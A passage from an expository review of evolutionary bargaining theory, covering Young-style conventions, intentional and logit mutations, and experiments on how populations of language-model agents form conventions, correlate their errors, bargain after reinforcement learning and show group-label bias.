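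When Weisbuch scattered the labels at random and gave agents eight neighbours, the link between label and demand held only over short distances. No regular pattern formed, because the random layout lacked the chessboard's structure.

### The same border under different rules

The effect of the learning rule is easiest to see when the network stays the same. In this example, blue and green agents alternate on a grid like the squares of a chessboard, and a straight border separates a district where they divide equally from one where they divide 70/30 in favour of blue agents. Like the line example, this one relies only on the payoff table.

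If each agent deals with its four nearest neighbours, all of the other colour, an agent just beyond the border has one partner in four who demands 50. That is slightly less than the 2/7 a blue agent needs to switch to 50, so the border doesn't move when agents play best replies.

Copying does not move the border either, although Alexander and Skyrms found that it almost always spreads equality among unlabelled agents. Suppose each agent copies the most successful of its four diagonal neighbours, who share its colour. Blue agents on the equal side of the border earn 200 and see blue agents across it earning 210, so they switch to demanding 70. Meanwhile, green agents on the unequal side earn 120 and see green agents across it earning 150, so they switch to demanding 50. The new demands clash, both groups earn nothing, and in the next generation both switch back. The agents at the border keep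 alternating, but the border stays in place because the blue agents being copied owe their earnings to green partners who demand 30.

When agents have more partners, the learning rule determines whether equal division spreads. Suppose each agent deals with all 24 agents of the other colour within three rows and columns. If agents make their best reply to all 24, the blue agents in the first two columns beyond the border switch to 50. The green agents in the first column then have 17 partners demanding 50, so they switch too, and equal division spreads over the grid. If agents instead reply only to the most common demand among their partners, those in the first column face 10 demands of 50 and 14 demands from the unequal district, so the border does not move.

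## How the kind of mutation changes the outcome, for people and for AI agents

Whether an unequal convention ends depends on both which unusual demands agents meet and how they respond to them. In Young's model, an agent that mutates picks any of the three demands with equal probability. At the equal split, it is as likely to demand 20 points less as 20 points more, and mistakes that lose many points are as likely as mistakes that lose few. Real bargainers probably behave differently, and researchers have changed this assumption in two ways.

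The first change is that mistakes become rarer the more payoff they lose, whereas uniform mutations are equally likely regardless of the loss. This happens under the logit rule, where an agent chooses each demand with a probability proportional to e<sup>β × expected payoff</sup>. A higher β means fewer mistakes.

The direction of mutations also changes. Unintentional mutations can raise or lower a demand, but intentional ones only raise it, because the agent is trying out a convention that would give it a higher payoff if the other side went along.

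### One set of payoffs, two long-run conventions

Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, show how much direction can matter. Their example is a contract game, a stricter relative of the demand game in which two players get nothing unless they name the same contract. There are three contracts:

| Contract | Payoff to row players | Payoff to column players | Product |
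|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| C | 36 | 1 | 36 |

With uniform mutations, B lasts in the long run because it takes the largest share of players to upset it. Under A, a row player gets only 5, so it switches to C once 5/41 of column players, about 12 percent, name C. Under C, a column player gets only 1, so it switches to A once 1/61 of row players name A. Under B, neither side switches until at least a quarter of the other side names something else. B is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, in this case a third.

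The easy exits from A and C are odd, though. Column players get 60 under A, yet they end it by naming a contract that would pay them 1. Intentional mutations rule this out, so only row players have a reason to deviate from A. Three quarters of them must hold out for B before column players accept 20 instead of 60. Leaving C also takes three quarters of one group, while leaving B takes 12/17, or about 71 percent.

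Naidu and colleagues add up these shares with Young's tree method. The lowest totals are 1.46 for A, 1.50 for B and 1.69 for C, so A now lasts. A is the Nash bargaining solution, the contract with the largest product of payoffs. Changing only the direction of the mistakes gives column players 60 instead of 20.

Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, worked out what happens when mistakes also depend on their cost. For contract games with many closely spaced contracts, each of the four combinations selects a different solution:

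| | Unintentional | Intentional |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
| **Logit** | Logit bargaining solution | Egalitarian, with equal payoffs |

The egalitarian result arises because intentional deviators ask for only slightly more than they have. Whatever the convention, about half of either group must then deviate before the other side gives way. The conventions differ in how much a deviator loses, and poor agents lose the least. The hardest convention to leave is therefore the one that gives the poorest agent as much as possible.

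The logit bargaining solution was new and, strangely, it can give a group less when the group's best possible payoff rises, because members are then more tempted to abandon conventions that already treat them well.

### The demand game is less sensitive

The kind of mutation matters less in the Nash demand game. In *Positive feedback in coordination games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017) found that three of the four combinations of mutation type and choice rule select the Nash bargaining solution. The fourth, intentional mutations under the logit rule, selects a division with more equal payoffs.

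The kind of mutation changes the outcome when the two groups value the surplus differently. Suppose each percentage point is worth four units of payoff to a blue agent and one to a green agent. The Nash solution gives each side 50 percent. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's formula implies that intentional logit mutations would give blue agents about a third and green agents two thirds. Blue agents lose more payoff when a demand is refused, so they try demanding a larger share less often. Without the intentional restriction, green agents also make mistaken concessions that lose them little payoff, and these bring the division back to 50 percent.

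If both groups value the surplus the same way, all four combinations select the equal split. The kind of mutation therefore mainly changes how long a biased convention lasts, not what eventually replaces it.

Group size can still affect which group gets more. Naidu and colleagues find that when agents respond to the whole other group, intentional mutations favour the smaller group, because it needs fewer deviators to reach the required share. With 10 blue agents and 20 green ones who value the surplus alike, their formula gives blue agents two thirds. The opposite usually happened in O'Connor's simulations with mild inequality, where the smaller group learned faster and settled for less. The two results describe different periods. O'Connor's agents were forming their first convention, while Naidu and colleagues calculate where a population spends its time in the very long run.

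### The 30/50/70 game when mistakes have a price

With uniform mutations and samples of ten, three mutations could end a 70/30 convention and four could end the equal split. Under the logit rule, each mutation also has a price, the payoff that the agent expects to lose by making it. Hwang and Rey-Bellet measure the difficulty of an exit by adding up these losses. For the three-demand game, the main exits cost:

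| Convention | Mutation | Loss each time | Mutations needed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | Disadvantaged agents demand 50 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| 70/30 | Favoured agents demand 50 | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Equal split | One group's agents demand 30 | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| Equal split | One group's agents demand 70 | 50 | 4 | 200 |

The likeliest way out of inequality is still for three disadvantaged agents to demand 50, each losing the 30 it would have had. The likeliest way out of equality has changed to eight unnecessary concessions, which lose 20 each, or 160 in total. Four demands for 70 would also be enough, but they lose 50 each, or 200 in total.

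These totals assume that every mutation is of one kind. A mixed route out of equality has a slightly lower total, because a sample of ten forces rounding. After seven green concessions, a blue agent that samples them expects 49 from demanding 70 and 50 from demanding 50, so it gives up only 1 by demanding 70. Four such demands can lead green agents to demand 30, for a total of 144. Mixing does not lower the total for leaving inequality below 90.

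Equality is still the convention that lasts, and by a wider margin than with uniform mutations. Suppose β makes a disadvantaged agent 100 times as likely to demand 30 as 50. The chance of three demands for 50 in a row is then roughly one in a million, while the chance of the 144-point exit from equality is roughly one in four billion, or 4,000 times smaller. With uniform mutations at 1 percent each, the gap is only a factor of 100. Both factors ignore the number of ways in which the mutations can happen.

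If mutations are also intentional, nobody at the equal split concedes by mistake. The agents who deviate must then lose a total payoff of 200 to move the population away from equality, and still 90 to move it away from inequality.

The logit rule also makes lock-in depend on the stakes. If the surplus doubles in value, every loss doubles, and the one-in-a-million chance of exit from inequality becomes one in a trillion. Raising β has the same effect. A population of agents that almost never make a mistake that lowers their payoff therefore stays in an unequal convention far longer, even though each agent bargains well in individual deals.

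### How people deviate

Laboratory experiments suggest that people deviate less often when deviating would reduce their payoff more, and that their deviations are mostly intentional. Hwang and colleagues ran sessions with 100 students in Hong Kong. In each session, two groups of ten played a contract game with five options for 200 rounds. Participants knew their own payoffs but not the other group's, so they could not simply apply a fairness norm from outside the laboratory.

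More than 90 percent of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 that were not, 844 could have paid the deviator at least as much if the other side had followed. People also deviated more when their best reply paid them less. Both groups deviated about 11 percent of the time under the conventions that treated them worse, compared with 2 or 3 percent under better ones.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet report two other experiments that support the same conclusion. Mäs and Nax (2016) studied people who interacted with neighbours in a network and found that 96 percent of decisions were best replies. Deviations were rarer when they reduced the person's payoff more, and when the best reply was the person's preferred option. Lim and Neary (2016) found that participants deviated 2.25 percent of the time when the best reply was their preferred option and 20.85 percent of the time when it was not.

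Rates like these would make some biased conventions fragile. If disadvantaged people demanded 50 in 20.85 percent of their dealings, a favoured partner's random sample of ten would contain three or more such demands about a third of the time. But these experiments used coordination games, in which a low demand is not safe. In the Nash demand game, people who can be sure of 30 may be less willing to risk it by demanding 50. The experiments were also too short to show which convention would last. Hwang and colleagues' five sessions ended in three different conventions.

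In pilot sessions where people could see each other's payoffs, all three groups settled on the convention with equal payoffs within a few rounds. People brought a norm with them and hardly needed mutations to reach that convention. Whether AI agents do the same depends on their training and the information they have.

### What learning means for an AI agent

An AI agent built on a language model can learn from past deals in at least three ways. Its operator can put a record of recent deals in the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. The agent can keep notes and consult them later. A developer can also retrain the model on past deals, which changes its behaviour even when its context contains no record of them.

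Learning from context comes closest to Young's model, but it doesn't always happen. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro compete for network capacity and choose production levels. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round only made best replies and converged on the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their actions slowly and explored little. Agents told nothing about the number of rounds switched unpredictably between the two styles.

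The instruction, which most users would write without thinking about game theory, therefore helps determine the learning rule. The agents cooperated instead when prompts explained how all players could gain by holding back. Fairness was central to their written reasoning, and when they didn't know another player's payoffs, they assumed those payoffs were like their own. An agent that reasoned this way about dividing a surplus might resist a 70/30 split from the start. Yao and colleagues also found that an agent's concern for the others' payoffs fell almost to zero as soon as another player stopped cooperating.

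In some settings, agents hardly learn. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested bidders based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, over 15 rounds of auctions. In first-price auctions, their average deviation from the optimal bid was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) had 18 agents choose routes through a network for 40 rounds. Agents given the summary of past play that brought them closest to equilibrium switched routes far less often than two standard learning algorithms did.

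If an agent's demands don't respond to what its partners do, mutations on the other side can't change them. Three refused demands would end a 70/30 convention only if the favoured agents noticed the refusals and changed their demands in response. An agent that ignores its history can keep an unequal pattern going just by repeating its usual demand.

Theory gives some reason to expect that reasoning agents will learn to reply well to each other, but not that they will divide equally. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents who learn to predict each other's play will eventually play a Nash equilibrium of each round's game. One version of the theorem requires each agent to start with a limited list of possible partner strategies that includes the true one. In the demand game, a 70/30 division is consistent with this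 result because it is a Nash equilibrium, as 50/50 is.

Under one rule the theorem covers, an agent predicts its partner's most likely action and replies only to that. This resembles the simpler rule that Poza and colleagues tested, and it removes equality's advantage under the logit rule too. With samples of ten and ties that can go either way, five unusual demands are enough to change a prediction. Five favoured agents can end inequality by conceding 20 each, and five agents at the equal split can end equality in the same way, so the total concession is 100 in either case.

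A model retrained to imitate past deals in which green agents accepted 30 will tend to accept 30 on behalf of green users, whether or not it calculates a best reply. Clearing an agent's history would not remove the convention, because it is then in the model's parameters.

### What mutation means for an AI agent

For AI agents, mutations have at least three sources:

| Source | Direction | Agents that change together |
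|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the model's output | Up or down | Usually one |
| A user's instructions | Whichever way the user wants | One, or everyone who uses the same prompt |
| A model update | Whichever way the new training leans | All agents that run the model |

A language model's randomness resembles the logit rule. The model usually picks each piece of text with a probability proportional to e<sup>score/temperature</sup>, where temperature is a setting that controls how varied the output is. But the scores measure how well each piece of text fits what the model has learned, not how much the agent expects to earn, so demands that lower its expected payoff are rare only if training has made them rare.

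The available evidence suggests that LLMs often have their own fixed habits instead. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) analysed seven LLMs in several games, including one in which players make claims about a hidden number and can challenge each other's bluffs. The LLMs bluffed at rates from 11 to 73 percent. A fixed rate for each LLM predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium or logit model the researchers tested.

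Rewording the prompt also changed these habits in some models. Under a new framing, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 percent to about 65 percent, while that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku stayed near 59 percent. If a marketplace rewrote its standard instructions, it could cause many mutations at once among agents based on one model and none among agents based on another.

Other studies find that models do respond to stakes and setbacks. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied all payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Three models from 2024 still changed how much they cooperated, as expected if payoffs affect how often they deviate. Playing in Vietnamese instead of English sometimes made as much difference as using another model. So if two groups of users write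 to their agents in different languages, language could affect the agents' demands the way a label does.

In rock-paper-scissors, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that people reacted to losses in various ways, while many AI models made the same kind of switch more than 60 percent of the time. If agents reacted to refused demands in a similarly uniform way, those with similar experiences would tend to change their demands in the same direction. Theoretical models that assume rare, independent mistakes would then underestimate how often several agents deviate together.

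A user's instruction is the clearest case of an intentional mutation. Someone who has seen others get 50 may tell their agent to ask for 50, but a user in a hurry may tell the agent to accept whatever closes the deal. Such concessions can weaken the equal split as well as the unequal one, especially if other agents can't tell whether a concession comes from a user's hurry or from a lasting change in what the other side will accept.

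### What reinforcement learning does to bargaining

Language models not trained to negotiate often concede too easily. Developers have begun to change this with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer model to haggle over Amazon products with a fixed seller model. The buyer's reward was its share of the gain from trade, or nothing if there was no deal.

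The buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

1. In the first 12 rounds of training, its opening offers fell sharply.
2. In rounds 12 to 20, the offers were so low that sellers often walked away.
3. In rounds 20 to 30, it made more moderate offers and closed more deals.
4. In rounds 30 to 60, it lowered its offers again but kept sellers talking, and it closed about 90 percent of feasible deals.

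By the end, its share of the gain in completed deals had risen from 24 percent to 84 percent. GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model without this training, got 44 percent. In one example, a buyer with a budget of $56 opened at $50 before training. After training, it opened at $10 and closed at $30.

The deadlock phase resembles a wave of intentional mutations. The buyer asked for more than its partners would accept and lost deals until it asked for less. The seller could not learn from the refusals, so only the buyer adapted. In a marketplace where both sides learn, a long enough deadlock might make the sellers concede first. Every copy of the buyer would also go through the phase at the same time.

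The seller was fixed, so the 84 percent reflects what the buyer learned to do against one particular partner. Against a seller instructed to refuse nearly all offers, the trained buyer got only 13 percent in completed deals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also trained buyers against a fixed seller and found that the benefit depended on the training conditions. With one training method, the buyer's utility rose by 0.37 on a normalised scale in the condition it had trained for, and by 0.10 to 0.22 in the others.

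Training also changes which mistakes agents make. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models in several negotiation tasks and found that, most consistently, they became more selective about making concessions. In price haggling, the share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3 percent. If training removes needless concessions but leaves occasional high demands, mutations become closer to intentional ones. In the 30/50/70 game, this closes the easier exit from equality and leaves the 90-point exit from inequality open. But favoured agents that have learned to hold firm may need to see more refusals before they lower their demands.

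When both sides train for their own reward, both can become greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about splitting items. Standard reinforcement learning led to greedy play in every game. In the splitting game without messages, agents learned to claim as much as possible of every item, even items worth little to them.

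That result doesn't carry over directly to the demand game. In Piche and colleagues' games, excessive claims only scale each other down, so two agents that both demand everything still get half of each item. In the demand game they would get nothing, and training would have to move at least one of them to a lower demand. Which agent lowers its demand could depend on small differences early in training, just as early dealings can decide which group gets 70.

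Other training methods produce different outcomes. Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's actions affect its partner's rewards. Most of these agents cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. In the splitting game without messages, they averaged about 110 points each against copies of themselves, compared with 82.5 for greedy agents. But two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so the same method can lead a population to different conventions.

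### When many agents change at once

Stochastic stability analysis counts mutations on the assumption that they occur independently. If ten disadvantaged agents each have an independent 1 percent chance of demanding 50, three or more of them do so about once in 9,000 draws. If all ten run the same model, and an update has a 1 percent chance of making it demand 50, they all change together about once in 100 draws.

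Shared updates therefore make an unequal convention much easier to leave, but they also make an equal one easier to leave. Ending the equal split takes at least four demands for 70. Ten independent agents produce that many about once in 500,000 draws, while a shared update to demanding 70 again has a one in 100 chance. The equal split was harder to end than an unequal convention because it took one more accident, but that difference doesn't matter when a single update changes all ten agents. Which convention lasts then depends on which way updates tend to push demands.

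There is good evidence, mostly from forecasting and question answering, that models make similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that used the same model (1 would mean they always erred together). Ten such agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can share strategies and biases as well as errors.

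Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the prediction markets, the correlation between different models was 0.40. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, possibly because the companies train on similar data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can overstate a group's diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

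Even partial correlation can undermine calculations that assume independence. Suppose ten agents each demand 50 with a probability of 1 percent, and their choices have a correlation of 0.40. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated choices, three or more agents demand 50 about once in 70 draws. With a fully shared update, this would happen only once in 100 draws, because all ten would have to change together. Nobody has shown that bargaining demands are as strongly correlated as forecasting errors.

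An update changes an agent's habits but not necessarily its evidence. If blue agents' notes still record green partners who demanded 30, a new model that replies well to those notes will keep demanding 70. An update can end the convention only if it changes what some agents demand despite their notes, and does so for long enough that the other side learns from the new demands. Operators could also time updates for this purpose.

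### Whether faster dealing shortens the wait

If an unequal convention lasted a million dealings on average, it would last about 2,700 years among people who deal once a day, and so would outlive their society. Among agents that deal a thousand times a day, it would last less than three years, and their marketplace might outlive it.

However, small changes to the agents can lengthen the wait by much more than a thousandfold increase in speed shortens it. For example, doubling a favoured agent's memory from 20 demands to 40 can make it about 8,000 times less likely to remember enough demands for 50 that it gives way. An agent that dealt a thousand times as fast but remembered twice as much could therefore take longer to change, even in calendar time.

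Greater reliability has a similar effect. Under the logit rule, suppose a better model makes a disadvantaged agent's refused demands 100 times rarer, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Three such demands in a row become a million times rarer, so even with a thousandfold increase in speed, the wait would be about a thousand times as long. The only exceptions are mutations that many agents share, because their frequency depends on how often developers and users change the agents, not on how many separate mistakes must coincide.

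## Do language-model agents form conventions that none of them prefers?

Most of the results so far come from simple programs that follow learning rules researchers wrote. Since 2025, several teams have studied what populations of language-model agents settle on. Nearly all of these experiments use games in which every agent gains equally from agreement, so they show whether such agents form conventions, but not whether one group will keep accepting a 30 percent share.

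A language model has no stake in the options, so "prefers" here means that an agent picks one option more often than the other when other agents' choices don't sway it toward either.

### Agreement on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had 24 language-model agents play the naming game, in which two players each choose a name and are rewarded if the names match. A program repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see both players' picks and the points from its last five interactions. The instructions were to earn as many points as possible and did not mention a wider population.

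The agents in each population all ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. Matches were rare at first, but then one letter became dominant. All the populations except those running Llama 2, the oldest model, agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents took about as many rounds as smaller ones, and agents still reached agreement when they had 26 letters to choose from.

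Other models mostly behave the same way. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached a convention did so faster than the classical naming-game program, which needs a median of 2,076 interactions. The fastest model was 28 times as fast and the slowest twice as fast. Two models did not reach a convention.

Some letters won far more often than others, although interchangeable letters should have won about equally often. The favourites also differed between models. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list every time, so its order could not explain this. They therefore tested single agents with empty memories. Given the whole alphabet, both single agents and populations overwhelmingly picked "A". With ten letters that did not include "A", single agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 had no statistically detectable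 favourite, but populations of these agents did.

### How small leanings add up

To find the source of this collective bias, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents chose as follows:

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| A match on M | 99% |
| A match on Q | Under 1% |
| Picked Q, partner picked M | 95% |
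| Picked M, partner picked Q | Under 1% |
| Picked Q against M, then M against Q | 55% |
| Picked M against Q, then Q against M | 85% |

Agents repeat their letter after a match and switch to their partner's after a mismatch. These habits favour neither letter. If a share *p* of agents pick M, then *p*<sup>2</sup> of all agents match on M and stay with it, while *p*(1 − *p*) pick Q, meet a partner who picked M, and switch to M. The two groups add up to *p* again, so only chance would change M's share.

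The histories in the last two rows of the table are mirror images. After the first, the agent picks Q 45 percent of the time. If it treated the letters alike, it would pick M equally often after the second, but it picks M 85 percent of the time. The model favors M when its memory holds a mixed record, but shows no such bias when its memory is empty.

Even a modest leaning of this kind quickly produces a large majority. Suppose agents that matched in the last round repeat their letter, and agents that failed to match choose M 60 percent of the time instead of 50. In a large population that starts evenly divided, 55 percent pick M after one round, 74 percent after five and 89 percent after ten. The share grows because each round's extra picks of M make matches on M more likely in the next round.

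The leaning can also undo an existing convention. When Ashery and colleagues started Llama 3.1 populations in full agreement on Q, the agents drifted to M without outside influence, while agreement on M held.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that such results look the same whether agents develop a convention or reproduce what their training data contain about similar games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the collective bias differ between models, which is hard to explain by leaked data alone. The reply is persuasive about which letter the agents settle on, since no textbook recommends M over Q, but less persuasive about why they agree at all, because a model that recognises a coordination game may have learned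 that players are supposed to converge. The same doubt would apply to the demand game, where a model may have learned that people usually split equally.

### Why larger populations are more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies how the number of agents affects the outcome. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, then used these stored probabilities to simulate very large populations without querying the models every time. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them related to gender, race or other social categories.

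Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial leaning and sometimes created a leaning where there had been none. It could also reverse the leaning, so that a population settled on the option its members had picked less often at the start. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight" on their own, but populations of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

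The winning convention becomes more predictable as the population grows. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose from 63 percent to 72, 98 and then 100 percent with increasing population size. A few chance matches can make either word win in a small group, but in a larger one they average out, so the population's leaning toward one word determines the result. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

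A bias that all agents share does not fade as the population grows, unlike the chance inequality in Poza and colleagues' simulations. If a model were slightly more likely to concede to agents with blue icons than to those with green ones after a mixed record, a large enough marketplace might reach the same unequal convention every time, so restarting it would not remove the inequality.

Flint and colleagues also calculated which agreements are stable in an infinitely large population. For most combinations of model and words, either both agreements were stable or only the favoured one was. Lock-in by history requires both to be stable, so that a population that starts out agreed on the less favoured word stays there. If only the favoured agreement is stable, the population leaves the other, as the Llama 3.1 agents left Q.

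### Opinions that agents lean against

A population can also stay with a choice that each member still leans against. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had groups of 50 agents choose between two opposed opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others currently supported and stated its own choice. Agents had no memory and earned no points.

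Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described almost all the choices. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. An agent then chooses A with probability

½ × [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning, with positive values favouring A.

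Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly divided group picks A about 69 percent of the time. But if the group starts out almost unanimous for B, the majority outweighs the leaning, and the group settles with about 94 percent of agents supporting B. This trap exists only if β is greater than 1 and the leaning is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh reverses tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. A stronger leaning brings the group back to A from any start.

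More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell inside the limit for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a Gemini model and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues then tested the prediction on 20 random pairs per model, starting groups with 95 percent of agents on the side they leaned against. The formula correctly predicted for which pairs the groups would stay on that side and for which they would return. For example, Gemma agents always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, but they could stay on the disfavoured side of a question about gender classification.

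Chance will eventually end these states in a finite group, but the wait grows exponentially with the group's size, as in Axtell and colleagues' model. These agents lost nothing by switching to the other opinion, whereas an agent that departs from a 70/30 convention loses a deal. The experiment therefore shows how far conformity alone, without the threat of lost payoffs, can keep a population in one state.

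### Neighbours, memory and the learning rule

In those experiments, agents met at random or saw the whole group. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours. They used eight networks, four well mixed and four they call centralized, which have tighter clusters or long paths between agents. Agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash played the naming game with ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten interactions. The study included 432 runs of 1,600 interactions each.

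Many populations never agreed on one letter. More letters survived in the centralized networks, and longer memories left more of them alive in both kinds. Memory had opposite effects on how soon a population stopped changing:

| Interactions remembered | Well-mixed networks settled after | Centralized networks settled after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 interactions | 926 interactions |
| 10 | 615 interactions | 190 interactions |

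When agents had long memories, each cluster quickly settled on its own letter and kept it. About nine in ten pairings in the centralized networks still ended in a match, because most pairings were within a cluster. Agents that linked clusters matched less often because their neighbours used different letters. Poza and colleagues had attributed the patchwork on their lattice to similar communities, though their agents followed a fixed rule.

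Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested whether fictitious play or reinforcement learning better described the agents. In fictitious play, agents make the best reply to the choices they remember, as Young's agents do. Weisbuch's model uses reinforcement learning. Fictitious play fitted better at every memory length. They also gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95 percent of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 94 percent.

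Although fictitious play fits better, naming-game data cannot show whether a model weighs payoffs or looks only at its partners' most common choice. The best reply in the naming game is always the letter that partners have chosen most often, so both rules produce the same behavior. They produce different behavior in the demand game, where equal division loses its advantage if agents look only at the most common choice.

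### Which model's convention wins

Real marketplaces will contain different models. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed eight agents from each of three models in the same family, one large, one medium and one small. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, and its agents began with 20 copies of that label in memory. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory, dropping the oldest label there. The agents received no reward and were not told to agree.

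In all seven families, the population adopted the strongest model's label most often. Among three Gemma 4 models, the largest model's label won 78 percent of 108 runs, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. With only two models, the stronger model's label won 67 percent of runs in both the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81 percent for Claude and 83 percent for Qwen 3.5. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 percent of runs, so the advantage seems to come from a gap in capability rather than from one developer's style.

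Minegishi and colleagues trace the effect to how models use their memory. If 60 percent of an agent's memory is one label, for example, the agent outputs that label more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models exaggerate the majority most, so a large model keeps repeating its own label as others enter its memory, provided its own still makes up most of it. A smaller model's output is more mixed, so it reinforces its own label less and the larger model's label can spread.

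In the demand game, exaggerating the majority could help or hurt a strong model, depending on which side early dealings had favoured. A strong model that kept demanding 70 through a run of refusals might outlast its partners, much as the slower-learning group does in O'Connor's simulations. But one that had mostly met demands of 70 would keep demanding 30 just as steadily.

### What a group label does

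None of these agents could tell groups apart, and a population cannot sustain a biased convention without group labels. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran 500-turn simulations with six model families and switched the visibility of group labels on and off. Agents came to trust their own group more when they could see the labels.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effect of a group label from that of past dealings. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested each agent on single decisions, with and without the record of those rounds.

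In earlier studies of this kind, agents gave points away and could keep none. A group label alone produced strong favouritism, measured as the points given to the own-group member minus those given to the other. When agents could keep points, median favouritism fell from about six points to about two across the twelve models that had shown it. Observed history then mattered more, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of 15 OpenAI models.

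Chen also replaced the real record with invented ones. In one version each group favoured itself, and in another the agent's own group favoured the other group. Five of the 18 models illustrate the range:

| Model | Label alone, no points to keep | Label alone, points to keep | Added by real history | Invented history: groups favour themselves | Invented history: own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
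| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

The history effect grew as Chen lengthened the record from zero to 20 rounds, though in some models it reached its maximum after two. An agent that had watched Blue agents favour each other also favoured a Blue newcomer it had never dealt with, as a convention based on labels requires.

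GPT-6 Astra is the most interesting case for lock-in because either even division or favouritism could sustain itself, depending on the history the agents started with. When its agents created their own history, they divided points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and a test of that population would have found no bias. When the same model was given an invented history of favouritism, it continued the favouritism.

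The last column, which is relevant to the disadvantaged side, shows that on every model, agents that had watched their own group favour outsiders did the same. But an agent choosing between two recipients loses nothing by favouring the outsider, while a green agent that demands 30 gets less. Recipients also could not refuse, so no agent had to learn what the other side would accept. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect disappeared on GPT-4.1 mini, although it survived every rewording on nine stronger models.

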